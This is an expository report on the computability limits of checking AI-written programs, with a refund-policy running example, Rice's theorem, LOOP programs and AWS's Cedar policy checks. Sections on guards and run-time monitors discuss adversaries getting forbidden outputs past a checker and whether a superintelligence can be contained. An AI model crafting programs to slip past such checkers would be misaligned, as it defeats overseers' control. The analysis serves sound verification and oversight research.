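# Decidability versus expressiveness in choosing languages for AI-generated programs

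## Programs written by AI, and what it means to check them

The choice of a programming language determines both which computations a program can express and which questions about its programs an algorithm can always answer. A general-purpose language such as Python can express any computation that a computer can carry out, so no algorithm can answer every question about what Python programs do. A more restricted language, such as one without open-ended loops, makes some of those questions answerable but cannot express some computations. The mathematics behind this trade-off dates from 1936, but the trade-off now matters in practice to many more people because AI systems write so much code.

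More than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Work piles up at this approval stage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 300 million work events at 718 firms, found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so part of the gain in coding speed never reached the firms' output. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that the problem is wider and that agents write software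 faster than anyone can verify it.

If people cannot read everything AI writes, a program has to do some of the checking. In this report, the *artifact* is the program, configuration, query or policy that the AI has written and someone will run or apply. The *checker* is the program that inspects the artifact before use and accepts or rejects it. The language the artifact is written in limits what the AI can put into it, and therefore what the checker has to handle.

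### A refund rule

Suppose a shop asks an AI to write its refund rule. The rule is a small program. It receives the details of an order and produces an amount in dollars, which the shop then pays. The shop has one firm requirement, that no single refund ever exceeds $500. If r(x) stands for the amount that rule r pays on order x, the checker must establish that

for every order x, if r finishes on x, then r(x) ≤ 500.

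It is hard to check that a program handles every order correctly, because an order can contain any number of items. There are therefore infinitely many possible orders, and a program that passes a thousand tests could still fail on the next order.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already uses AI to write rules of this kind. In one of its services, policies decide whether an AI agent may use a tool such as a refund processor. Customers can state their rules in ordinary English, and the service converts them into a policy language named Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the steps. A language model drafts the policy. A first check compares the draft with a schema, which lists the tools and parameters that exist. A second check turns the policy into a mathematical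 formula and looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, the author meant to permit a refund if the customer's tier was Gold or Platinum, but the policy requires it to be both, which is impossible.

The second check works because Cedar has no loops and no stored state. AWS considers languages like Python "too difficult to analyze". A Cedar policy can compare one refund with 500, but it keeps no record of earlier events, so AWS added a second language, Dogwood, which can refer to them. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows a rule that blocks any refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge within the last 30 minutes. Cedar's analysis tools can't handle policies with such conditions, and InfoQ (2026) reports that this is why AWS built a separate language.

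### What a checker can establish

A property of a program is *syntactic* if it depends on how the text is written, and *semantic* if it depends only on what the program computes or does. "The text contains no number above 500" is syntactic, and a checker can settle it by reading the text once. "The rule never pays more than 500" is semantic, and the syntactic check is not a reliable substitute for it. A rule that pays 300 for the item plus 300 for late delivery passes the syntactic check but pays 600. A rule that pays 20 on every order above 1,000 fails the check even though it never pays more than 500.

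A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that lacks the required property, and *complete* if it never rejects an artifact that has it. The number-reading checker is neither. A checker that accepts only rules whose sole payment step reads "pay the smaller of this amount and 500" is sound, because the payment cannot exceed 500 whatever the rule does beforehand. It is not complete, because it rejects the rule "pay 20". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. A sound checker's usefulness in practice therefore depends on how many good artifacts it rejects.

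The same kind of error can affect a single refund. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its policy requires the amount to be *less than* 500. The policy blocks every refund over $500, but it also blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows.

A program is *total* if it gives a result on every input, and a language is total if all its programs are. The shop presumably wants a rule that is total and stays within the spending limit, but neither property guarantees the other. A rule that always pays 600 is total but breaks the limit. A rule that loops forever on every order is not total, but it stays within the limit because it never pays anyone.

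A language is *Turing-complete* if it can express every computation that a Turing machine can perform, including computations that never finish. The Turing machine is an abstract computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Python, Java and most other general-purpose languages are Turing-complete, so an AI writing the refund rule in one of them can use any method of calculation. Removing features from a language does not necessarily change this. Increment's *It doesn't have to be Turing complete to be useful* (2018), an essay by the software engineer Adam Vartanian, points out that some languages with very few operations are still Turing-complete, because those operations can be combined to reproduce the missing ones. A language can also become Turing-complete without people noticing. SQL:1999, a version of the standard language for querying databases, is Turing-complete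 because some of its expressions can call themselves.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. For any single input, such an algorithm always exists. If the question is whether one particular refund rule ever pays more than 500, then either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. But there may be no single algorithm that answers correctly for every rule an AI might submit. A property is decidable for a language exactly when some checker for it is sound, complete and certain to finish.

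Some questions that are not decidable are still *semi-decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always confirms a yes but may run forever when the answer is no. "Does this rule ever pay more than 500?" is semi-decidable. A checker can list all possible orders and run the rule for one step on the first order, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. It will eventually find an order that triggers an overpayment if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever without reporting that the rule is safe. This doesn't suit the shop, which wants confirmation that safe rules are safe.

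### The halting problem

Could a cleverer checker do better? For a Turing-complete language it could not, and the reason goes back to the *halting problem*: given a program and an input, does the program ever finish on that input? The question is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait. It is not decidable. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey once heard the proof from Turing in a railway carriage and promptly forgot it. Strachey (1965) later published a version only a few lines long, having found the proof much simpler than he had feared. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual modern form:

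1. Suppose that an algorithm T takes any program and any input and answers correctly, in finite time, whether the program finishes on that input.
2. Use T to build a new program q. Given the text of a program p, q applies T to find out whether p would finish with its own text as input. If the answer is yes, q enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once.
3. Now run q on its own text. If T's answer is that q finishes, q loops forever. If T's answer is that q does not finish, q stops.
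4. Either way T is wrong about q, which contradicts the first step. So T does not exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program finishes when given the column's text as input. The diagonal cells show what each program does on its own text, and q does the opposite in each case. The row for q therefore differs from every row in the table, which contradicts the assumption that the table includes every program.

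Turing's own argument, in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), concerned a slightly different question. His machines print the digits of a number and have no provision for stopping. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. He supposed that a machine D could tell the two apart, and used D to build a machine H that goes through the positive integers in order, treating each as the description of a machine. When D finds the first circle-free machine, H writes down the first digit of that machine's output. For the second circle-free machine, H writes down the second digit, and so on. Each stage takes finite time, so H is circle-free and D must classify it that way. But when H reaches its own description, it has to work out the next digit of its own output, and its instructions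 for doing so are to work out that same digit. H gets stuck there and prints no more digits, so it is also circular. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar halting proof to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook, though they think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. This "printing problem" is almost the same as the halting problem, since a program can print a special symbol just before it stops.

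The shop faces almost the same problem. For any program p and input x, we can write a refund rule that ignores the order, runs p on x, and pays 600 if p finishes. The rule overpays exactly when p finishes on x. A checker that could decide, for every rule in a Turing-complete language, whether the rule ever pays more than 500 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Rice's theorem extends this result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. An algorithm already exists that confirms every overpaying rule. If a second algorithm confirmed every safe rule, the checker could run the two side by side until one answered, and the question would be decidable. So no algorithm confirms every safe rule, and any sound checker for a Turing-complete language must fail to accept some rules that respect the limit.

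A checker can catch some programs that never halt by watching for loops. If a program returns to exactly the state it was in before, it will repeat itself forever. As Hamkins and Nenu note, the hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that is not there. A time limit removes the difficulty for a single input. As Gregory Chaitin remarks in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, one can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. But the shop cannot test every input this way, because its list of orders is endless.

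None of this rules out a proof that a particular refund rule is safe, so a checker can also require one with the artifact. Machines can check proofs about programs, and even about the limits of programs. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a computer program to a proof of the halting theorem by suggesting definitions and intermediate steps.

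### Three questions about a language

People who recommend restricted languages often call them "decidable", a word that can mean three different things. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* is documentation for Clarity, a language for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). It correctly explains that decidability is a property of problems, whereas Turing-completeness is a property of languages. Its next paragraph refers to "the fact that Clarity is decidable", a phrase that doesn't specify which problem about Clarity programs is decidable.

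Calling a language decidable might mean that an algorithm can always determine whether a given text belongs to it. This is how computability theorists use the term, and in that sense Python qualifies too, since its parser accepts or rejects any text in finite time. This guarantee is weak. Dogwood's compiler checks whether a policy is well formed and whether every name in it exists in the schema, but AWS warns that this does not confirm that the policy means what its author intended. For example, a refund rule with a limit of 5,000 is valid Dogwood even if the shop wanted a limit of 500.

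The claim might instead be that *every program in the language halts*. A language designer can prove this once for the whole language. According to Vartanian, the most common method is to ban unrestricted recursion (functions that call themselves) and loops whose number of repetitions isn't known before they begin. A checker can then establish that a program halts just by confirming that it belongs to the language. A language in which every program halts is called total, and it is never Turing-complete because it cannot express computations that never finish. But a language that isn't Turing-complete need not be total. Vartanian's example is a language whose only instruction is to loop forever, so none of its programs halts. Halting is also not a very demanding standard, since a refund rule that takes a thousand years to deliver the right amount still meets it.

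The shop's question is whether an algorithm can decide a given property for every program in the language, and the answer depends on the property as much as on the language. In the loop-forever language, "never pays more than 500" is decidable even though nothing halts, because the answer is always yes. In a total language the same property can be undecidable. Although every run of the rule ends, the checker has to cover an unlimited number of orders. Clarity's documentation does name a specific property, the resources a call will use. A tool can work these out before anyone runs the call, because the language has no recursion and every list has a declared maximum length. A limit on those resources does not limit what the contract pays out.

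## Rice's theorem and what it does and does not rule out

The shop might care about other semantic properties besides the $500 limit. It might also want a rule that refunds every order under $100 in full, or one that never refunds more than the customer paid. No algorithm can decide either property for all programs in a Turing-complete language. Neither needs its own proof, because Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that all such properties are undecidable.

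A program computes a *partial function*, which has a value on each input where the program finishes and no value elsewhere. A semantic property then amounts to a set S of partial functions, and a program has the property if the function it computes belongs to S. The property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does. The theorem, in modern terms, is this:

If S is non-trivial, no algorithm can take the text of any program and always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether the function the program computes belongs to S.

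Rice worked with sets of whole numbers, each given by a program that lists its members. He interpreted his theorem to mean that no general method can extract any information about the set from the program. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Much of the later argument about checking AI systems depends on that qualification.

### The proof, written as a refund rule

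Suppose that a checker C decides some non-trivial property, and let *loop* be the rule that runs forever on every order. Assume first that *loop* lacks the property, as it does if the property is "refunds every order under $100 in full". Since the property is non-trivial, some rule g has it. Now take any program p and any input x, and write this refund rule:

```
def refund(order):
    run(p, x)         # may never finish; ignore the result
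    return g(order)   # reached only if p finishes on x
```

If p finishes on x, the rule goes on to pay exactly what g would pay for any order, so it computes the same function as g and has the property. If p never finishes on x, the rule never gets past its first line, so it computes the same function as *loop* and lacks the property. C's answer for this rule therefore shows whether p finishes on x. Since C only reads the rule and always finishes, it would solve the halting problem, so C does not exist.

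In the other case, *loop* has the property, as it does with "never pays more than 500". Here g should be a rule that lacks the property, so that the constructed rule has it exactly when p does not finish on x. If g always pays 600, this is the earlier proof about the spending limit.

The proof assumes that C gives the same verdict on any two rules that compute the same function, so the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of how it runs. For example, "finishes on order 1 within 1,000 steps" is decidable, because a checker can run the rule for 1,000 steps and see whether it has finished. The proof also depends on the rule's first line, which runs an arbitrary program p. It therefore fails for languages too weak to express that line, although some questions about such languages are still undecidable and need a different proof.

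### Properties that a checker can confirm

Rice's theorem leaves open which properties are semi-decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem gives a necessary condition. If a property of partial functions is semi-decidable, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of it, meaning a finite list of inputs with their results, has the property. Informally, the only general way to learn what a program computes is to run it, and an algorithm that confirms a property after finitely many steps can have obtained results for only finitely many inputs. Rice conjectured much the same in 1953. He described a procedure that runs every program and accepts a program once its output includes all the members of some set on a given list of finite sets, and he guessed that no procedure could be more general.

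"Pays more than 500 on some order" meets the condition, because one order and its payment are enough to establish it. "Never pays more than 500" fails the condition because the rule *loop*, which produces no results, has this property. If the property were semi-decidable, every rule whose results extend *loop*'s empty list would also have it. Every rule's results extend the empty list, so even the rule that pays 600 would have the property, which is a contradiction.

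"Finishes on every order" is even harder to decide. No finite list of results covers every order, so no algorithm can confirm the property in every case where it holds. The opposite property, "fails to finish on some order", already holds for the empty list, so by the same argument as for overpayment, no algorithm can confirm it in every case either. By contrast, halting on one given order is semi-decidable.

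### Programs that act

Rice's theorem applies directly to a refund rule that returns an amount. A script for an AI agent may instead call the refund tool itself, repeatedly, and it could pay out $600 and then run forever without returning a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for such programs. It describes a program by its *trace*, the finite or infinite sequence of actions the program performs on an input, and considers policies that depend only on traces. Any such policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable. The proof above still works because the constructed program performs no actions while it runs p, so until p finishes, its trace is the same as that of a program that does nothing.

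Their main theorem applies to any language model output, including programs. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A *guard* is a checker that blocks or passes each output, and it is *exact* if it is both sound (it blocks every forbidden output) and complete (it passes every permitted one). For a model that can emit every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any sound guard must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

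A sound guard for an undecidable policy must wrongly block infinitely many outputs. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would make it exact, and no exact guard exists for such a policy. This holds even if nobody knows which outputs to list. Randomized guards also fail, since for any undecidable policy, every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output. If the policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound.

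The condition that the model can emit every finite string matters, because a guard has to be right only about outputs that can occur. Actual language models do not meet this condition, since they stop at some maximum length. Only finitely many outputs up to a fixed length are forbidden, so a guard that contained the complete list would be exact. But no algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit, since such an algorithm could be used to decide the policy for any output by producing the guard for its length. Amer and colleagues add that this does not show that any particular length-limited model lacks an exact guard, or even that its guard would need a lot of computation. They also note that the impossibility holds under a weaker condition, that the model can emit every program the proof constructs. For the shop, these programs are all the rules that run some p on some x and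 then pay 600.

### How often a checker must be wrong

A guard that errs on infinitely many outputs may still err rarely in use, because any probability distribution over outputs puts almost all of its weight on a finite set. Suppose a finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted members of that set is sound, and it wrongly blocks an output at most 0.1% of the time. The same construction works for any percentage below 100 and any policy, so Amer and colleagues conclude that undecidability puts no positive lower bound on a guard's average error. As with the length limit, the guard exists, but no single algorithm can construct it for every finite set, because that would require determining which members are permitted.

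A low average error also gives little protection when someone chooses outputs to defeat the guard. If an attacker makes a fraction α of the requests, gets a forbidden output through with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ, where σ is zero if the guard is sound. If one in 1,000 of a shop's requests comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and takes $10,000 with each success, the shop loses at least $5 per request on average, however good the guard is on ordinary traffic.

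### Watching the program run

A *monitor* inspects each action just before the program performs it, and can stop the program. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. For the spending limit, the monitor only has to compare each proposed refund with 500 and stop the program if the refund is larger. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so it can enforce the limit exactly, which no checker can do by reading programs in advance.

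Monitoring works only if someone can list the harmful actions and the monitor can see and block every action. Its advantage also disappears when the harm lies in what the program hands over. If an agent's script writes a second program to be run elsewhere, and the monitor must judge that program on delivery, Rice's theorem applies again. A monitor that can only block actions also cannot make a program do what it should. It can prevent an excessive refund, but it cannot make a stuck script pay a customer what the shop owes.

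### The argument that AI-written programs cannot be checked

People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that nobody can reliably check what an AI writes. For a non-trivial semantic property, the argument needs four premises:

1. Any program in a Turing-complete language may turn up.
2. The checker must give a verdict on every program before it runs.
3. The verdict must never be wrong, in either direction.
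4. The checker has nothing to work from except the program's text.

The argument is valid because no checker can satisfy all four, but a shop that wants safe refunds doesn't particularly need any of them.

Restricting the language makes premise 1 false. If the AI must write its refund rule in a language that can't express `run(p, x)`, the checker never receives the awkward rules. But the shop also loses any useful rules that the language excludes.

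Premise 2 no longer holds if the checker may answer "don't know". A shop that treats "don't know" as a rejection gets a sound checker that rejects some good rules, which amounts to giving up half of premise 3 instead. The checker rejects infinitely many good rules, but the shop loses by this only if an AI would actually have written one of them, which is an empirical question. Premise 2 also fails under run-time monitoring, because the monitor gives no verdict on the program before it runs.

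Some systems give up the other half of premise 3 and accept that a few bad programs will get through. One example is a system that uses a second language model to check the first one's output. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a policy specify the error rate it tolerates, the pattern of use it assumes, and the type of adversary it assumes.

Premise 4 no longer holds if the AI must submit a proof that its rule is safe. The checker then only has to follow the proof step by step, an approach called proof-carrying code. Some safe rules still have no proof in any given fixed, reliable system of logic. If they all had one, an algorithm could confirm every safe rule by trying all possible proofs one after another, which is impossible. But an AI that deliberately wrote a refund rule presumably had some reason to expect it to respect the limit, and such a reason is often the beginning of a proof.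 The safe rules that have no proof are probably ones nobody would think of submitting.

### Superintelligence and alignment

The best-known use of the argument concerns a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) suppose that a function Harm(R, D) determines whether a program R, given data D about the state of the world, would harm humans. They then construct a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and afterwards performs a harmful action. This program harms humans exactly when T finishes on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. The overpaying refund rule has the same structure, with an overpayment in place of the harmful action.

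The construction shows that no algorithm classifies every program correctly. To reach a conclusion about a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its input may include anything a Turing machine can run (premise 1). They consider the reply that one could restrict the machine, but reject it. They argue that formal verification is available only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a Turing-complete language and the whole state of the world as input.

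Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge object in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The researchers also question the added assumption. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons, and engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

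This reply seems correct about the impossibility claim. That claim also depends heavily on how the original paper defines containment. A strategy counts as containing the machine only if it allows every action that there is no reason to think harmful. The definition therefore requires an exact checker and excludes one that is merely sound, meaning that it never approves a harmful program but may block harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, a small positive rate of error will remain, but a sound checker's only errors are blocked harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that a checker must simulate the program it judges. The refund rule that ends by paying "the smaller of this amount and 500" is a counterexample, since a checker can approve it after reading that one step.

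CSER also remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This argument is weaker, because it is reassuring only if the program's author is not trying to get the program past the checker. CSER does concede that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but draw a more constructive conclusion. They call an AI model aligned if a *judge*, a program that looks at an input and the model's output, approves of the output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary models. Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle, but the paper points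 out that checking one computer this way requires a much larger one. A machine with a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

They propose building systems from parts that have proofs and applying the judge while the system runs. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one. For the shop, this means a wrapper that pays the amount the rule computes if that amount is at most 500, and otherwise pays nothing. The wrapper works however complicated the rule is, because judging one amount is easy even when judging the whole rule is impossible. This approach is much less useful for an AI that writes programs, because each output is itself a program, and a judge that has to determine what that program will do has to solve the original problem.

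Melo and colleagues also point out that if a model always halts and its inputs are all L bits long, a checker can try all 2^L inputs. They acknowledge that this is intractable. At a billion checks per second, trying every 100-bit input would take about 40 trillion years. The paper's earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), claims more broadly that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, which is true for inputs of fixed length but false in general.

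### Language models and the halting problem

Whether a program finishes on every input is among the hardest of these questions in theory, but software tools have been answering it for years. The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests such tools on C programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. The models had to classify each program as finishing on every input or running forever on some input, or answer that they could not tell. About 66% of the programs always finish.

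A model that answered "runs forever" also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of a path through the program that repeats without end. An existing verification tool, UAutomizer, checked whether the witness was valid. One example in the prompt is a program that reads a number x and keeps adding 2 while x is even. Its witness starts with an even x and follows the loop back to an even x.

The penalties for wrong answers are much larger than the rewards for correct ones. A correct "always finishes" earns 2 points, and a correct "runs forever" earns 1 if its witness is valid and 0 if it is not. "Unknown" also earns 0. A wrong "runs forever" loses 16 points, and a wrong "always finishes" loses 32. Answering "always finishes" therefore raises the expected score only if the chance that it is right exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. The researchers scored the models both on a single answer and on ten answers,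 recording "unknown" unless all ten agreed. The maximum possible score was 4,079.

| System | Type | Single answer | Ten answers must agree | Share recorded as "unknown" with ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | verification tool | 3,685 | – | – |
| UAutomizer | verification tool | 3,334 | – | – |
| AProVE | verification tool | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | language model | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
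| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | language model | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | language model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | language model | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | language model | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. The comparison is loose because the tools ran under the competition's limits of 15 minutes and four processor cores, while the models ran on much more expensive hardware. The weaker models gained most from the rule that all ten answers must agree. Qwen3-32B rose from 225 points to 2,895, mainly because it abstained where it had previously been wrong. Conventional tools also abstain. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes one that translates C programs into models of electronic circuits, and reports that it solved the second-largest number of SV-COMP's termination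 tasks, with no incorrect results.

The models were much worse at justifying their answers. When they correctly answered that a program can run forever, GPT-5 gave a valid witness only 41.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 40.7%. Most of the rejected graphs were well formed but did not describe a real endless run. Sultan and colleagues used one validator, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators approves it, so an official entry might have done somewhat better. The graph format may also have made the task harder. On 40 short programs, the researchers asked instead for a logical condition on the inputs, such as "x is below 0 and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of these right at the first attempt, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 more programs with products and squares in their conditions, it got about 77% right.

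None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, which rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program. The people who wrote SV-COMP's programs mostly had some purpose in mind, and a good guesser can be right about nearly all such programs. Scores fell as the programs got longer. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multithreaded programs, where it failed on about 15% of tasks, and it made almost no mistakes on simple loops and recursion. Nobody wrote the benchmark to fool a language model, so the scores are poor evidence about programs written to do so.

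For a shop that insists on proof, the witness rate matters more than the total score, but it covers only half of the problem. The scoring accepted "always finishes" without evidence, and that is the answer the shop most wants to rely on. The usual evidence for it is a *ranking function*, a whole number computed from the program's variables that gets smaller on every pass through a loop and can never drop below zero. Checking such a function is often far easier than finding one. More recent work, such as *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), uses language models to propose these functions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

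## Bounded loops and primitive recursion

LOOP is one of the simplest languages in which every program halts. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) used it in *The complexity of loop programs* to study how long programs run. LOOP can express nearly all the arithmetic that anyone uses, but some LOOP programs take longer to halt than anyone could wait.

### The LOOP language

A LOOP program works on *registers*, named storage places that each hold a whole number of any size, zero or larger. It has five kinds of instruction:

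- `X = 0` sets register X to zero.
- `X = X + 1` adds one to X.
- `X = Y` copies the number in Y into X.
- `LOOP X` and `END` enclose a block of instructions. The program repeats the block as many times as the number in X at the moment the loop begins.

Changing X inside the block does not change the number of repetitions. This program therefore doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the block runs five times and leaves X at 10. If the loop instead compared its count with the current value of X before each pass, it would never end.

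The proof that every program halts is by induction on how deeply loops are nested. A program with no loops halts after its last instruction. Suppose that all programs with loops nested at most n deep halt. A new loop around one of these programs repeats it a number of times fixed before the loop starts, so the resulting program also halts. A sequence of such programs halts too. Zimmermann (2012), in *Computability Theory*, gives this proof for a slightly stricter version of LOOP, in which a loop's block may not mention that loop's register.

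### Arithmetic with nested loops

Addition takes one loop, multiplication two and exponentiation three:

```
# X plus Y, result in X
LOOP Y
    X = X + 1
END

# X times Y, result in Z
Z = 0
LOOP Y
    LOOP X
        Z = Z + 1
    END
END

# X to the power Y, result in Z
Z = 0
Z = Z + 1
LOOP Y
    T = 0
    LOOP X
        LOOP Z
            T = T + 1
        END
    END
    Z = T
END
```

To compute 3², the last program starts with X = 3, Y = 2 and Z = 1. The outer loop runs twice. On the first pass, the middle loop adds Z to T three times, so T goes 1, 2, 3 and Z becomes 3. On the second pass Z is 3, so T goes 3, 6, 9 and Z ends at 9.

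LOOP has no instruction for subtraction, but Meyer and Ritchie show how to build it. This program lowers X by one:

```
A = 0
LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
END
```

X stays one behind A. If X starts at 3, it becomes 0, then 1, then 2, and the loop ends. Repeating the whole program Y times gives X − Y, or zero if Y is larger. This cut-off subtraction, written ∸, is enough to express the shop's spending limit. The smaller of an amount a and 500 is a ∸ (a ∸ 500). When a is 600, this gives 600 ∸ 100 = 500, and when a is 300, it gives 300 ∸ 0 = 300. A loop over a register that holds either 0 or 1 works as an "if" because it runs its block once or not at all.

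### Primitive recursive functions

The functions that LOOP programs compute are exactly the *primitive recursive* functions, which logicians had studied long before LOOP existed. The class starts with the constant zero, the function that adds one, and the functions that pick out one of several arguments. It also contains every function that one can build from these by substituting functions into each other and by *primitive recursion*, which defines a new function f from two existing functions g and h:

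f(x, 0) = g(x)
f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

Multiplication fits this pattern, because x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x.

Any such definition translates into a loop. The program sets F to g(x), then makes y passes, each replacing F with h(x, I, F), where I counts the passes so far. The reverse translation treats a block of instructions as a function from old register contents to new ones. If the function for a loop's body is primitive recursive, then primitive recursion on y defines the register contents after y repetitions. Setting y to the loop register's starting value gives the function that the whole loop computes.

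The class is very large. Meyer and Ritchie note that it includes the functions that give the xth prime number and the xth decimal digit of sin(½), and that finding any computable function outside it takes fairly careful analysis.

### Loop depth and running time

Meyer and Ritchie's main results concern what one can learn about a program's running time by reading it. They count each execution of an assignment as one step and ignore the `LOOP` and `END` lines. Their limits use a sequence of functions. The first, f₀, adds 2 to any number from 2 upwards (and gives 1 for 0 and 2 for 1). Each later function repeats the one before it:

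fₙ₊₁(x) = the result of applying fₙ x times, starting from 1.

| n | fₙ(x), for x above 0 | fₙ(3) | fₙ(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2ˣ | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | a tower of x twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 …) | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | f₃ applied x times, starting from 1 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

Their Bounding Theorem limits the running time of a program with k instructions, loops nested n deep, and largest input x. The number of steps is at most the result of applying fₙ k times, starting from x. At depth one this limit is 2ᵏ·x, so a program's running time grows at most linearly with its largest input. At depth two the limit is a stack of k exponentials with x at the top.

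Depth-two programs compute exactly the *elementary functions*, which logicians had defined without reference to programs. These are the functions built from cut-off subtraction using substitution, sums of the form f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) + … + f(x, y), and products of the same form. Damnjanovic (1994), in *Elementary Functions and LOOP Programs*, divided depth two into an infinite sequence of levels and proved that higher levels contain yes-or-no functions that lower ones lack.

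The converse also holds for depths of two or more. If a LOOP program, however deeply nested, computes a function within the time limit for depth n, another program can compute it with loops nested only n deep. The new program computes a number T at least as large as the old program's running time. It then loops T times, each time executing the old program's next instruction and using flags to track which one that is. For example, the exponentiation program above can be rewritten with two nested loops instead of three.

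The theorem's limit is a very loose estimate for a single program. Multiplying 3 by 2 with the program above takes seven steps, but the limit is a power tower of six twos with a 3 on top. A program can also set T to zero and then put `LOOP T` around an enormous computation, which never runs. Better estimates can cover many such cases but not all. Meyer and Ritchie proved that from depth three upwards, no algorithm can always determine whether a program stays within the limits for the next depth down. It is also undecidable whether two LOOP programs compute the same function.

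### The Ackermann function

Each LOOP program has a fixed depth, so a function that needs more depth as its input grows should be beyond all of them. The German mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann published the best-known example in 1928. The version in most textbooks, including Zimmermann's, has two arguments:

A(0, y) = y + 1
A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)
A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

For example, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. The values start small:

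| x | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | y + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | y + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2y + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 | 2^(y+3) − 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65,536 − 3 | 2^(2^65,536) − 3 | a tower of y + 3 twos, minus 3 |

The calculation always finishes. Every entry in row 0 has a value. If every entry in row x has a value, so does every entry in row x + 1, because the first is a value from row x, and each later one depends only on the entry before it and another value from row x.

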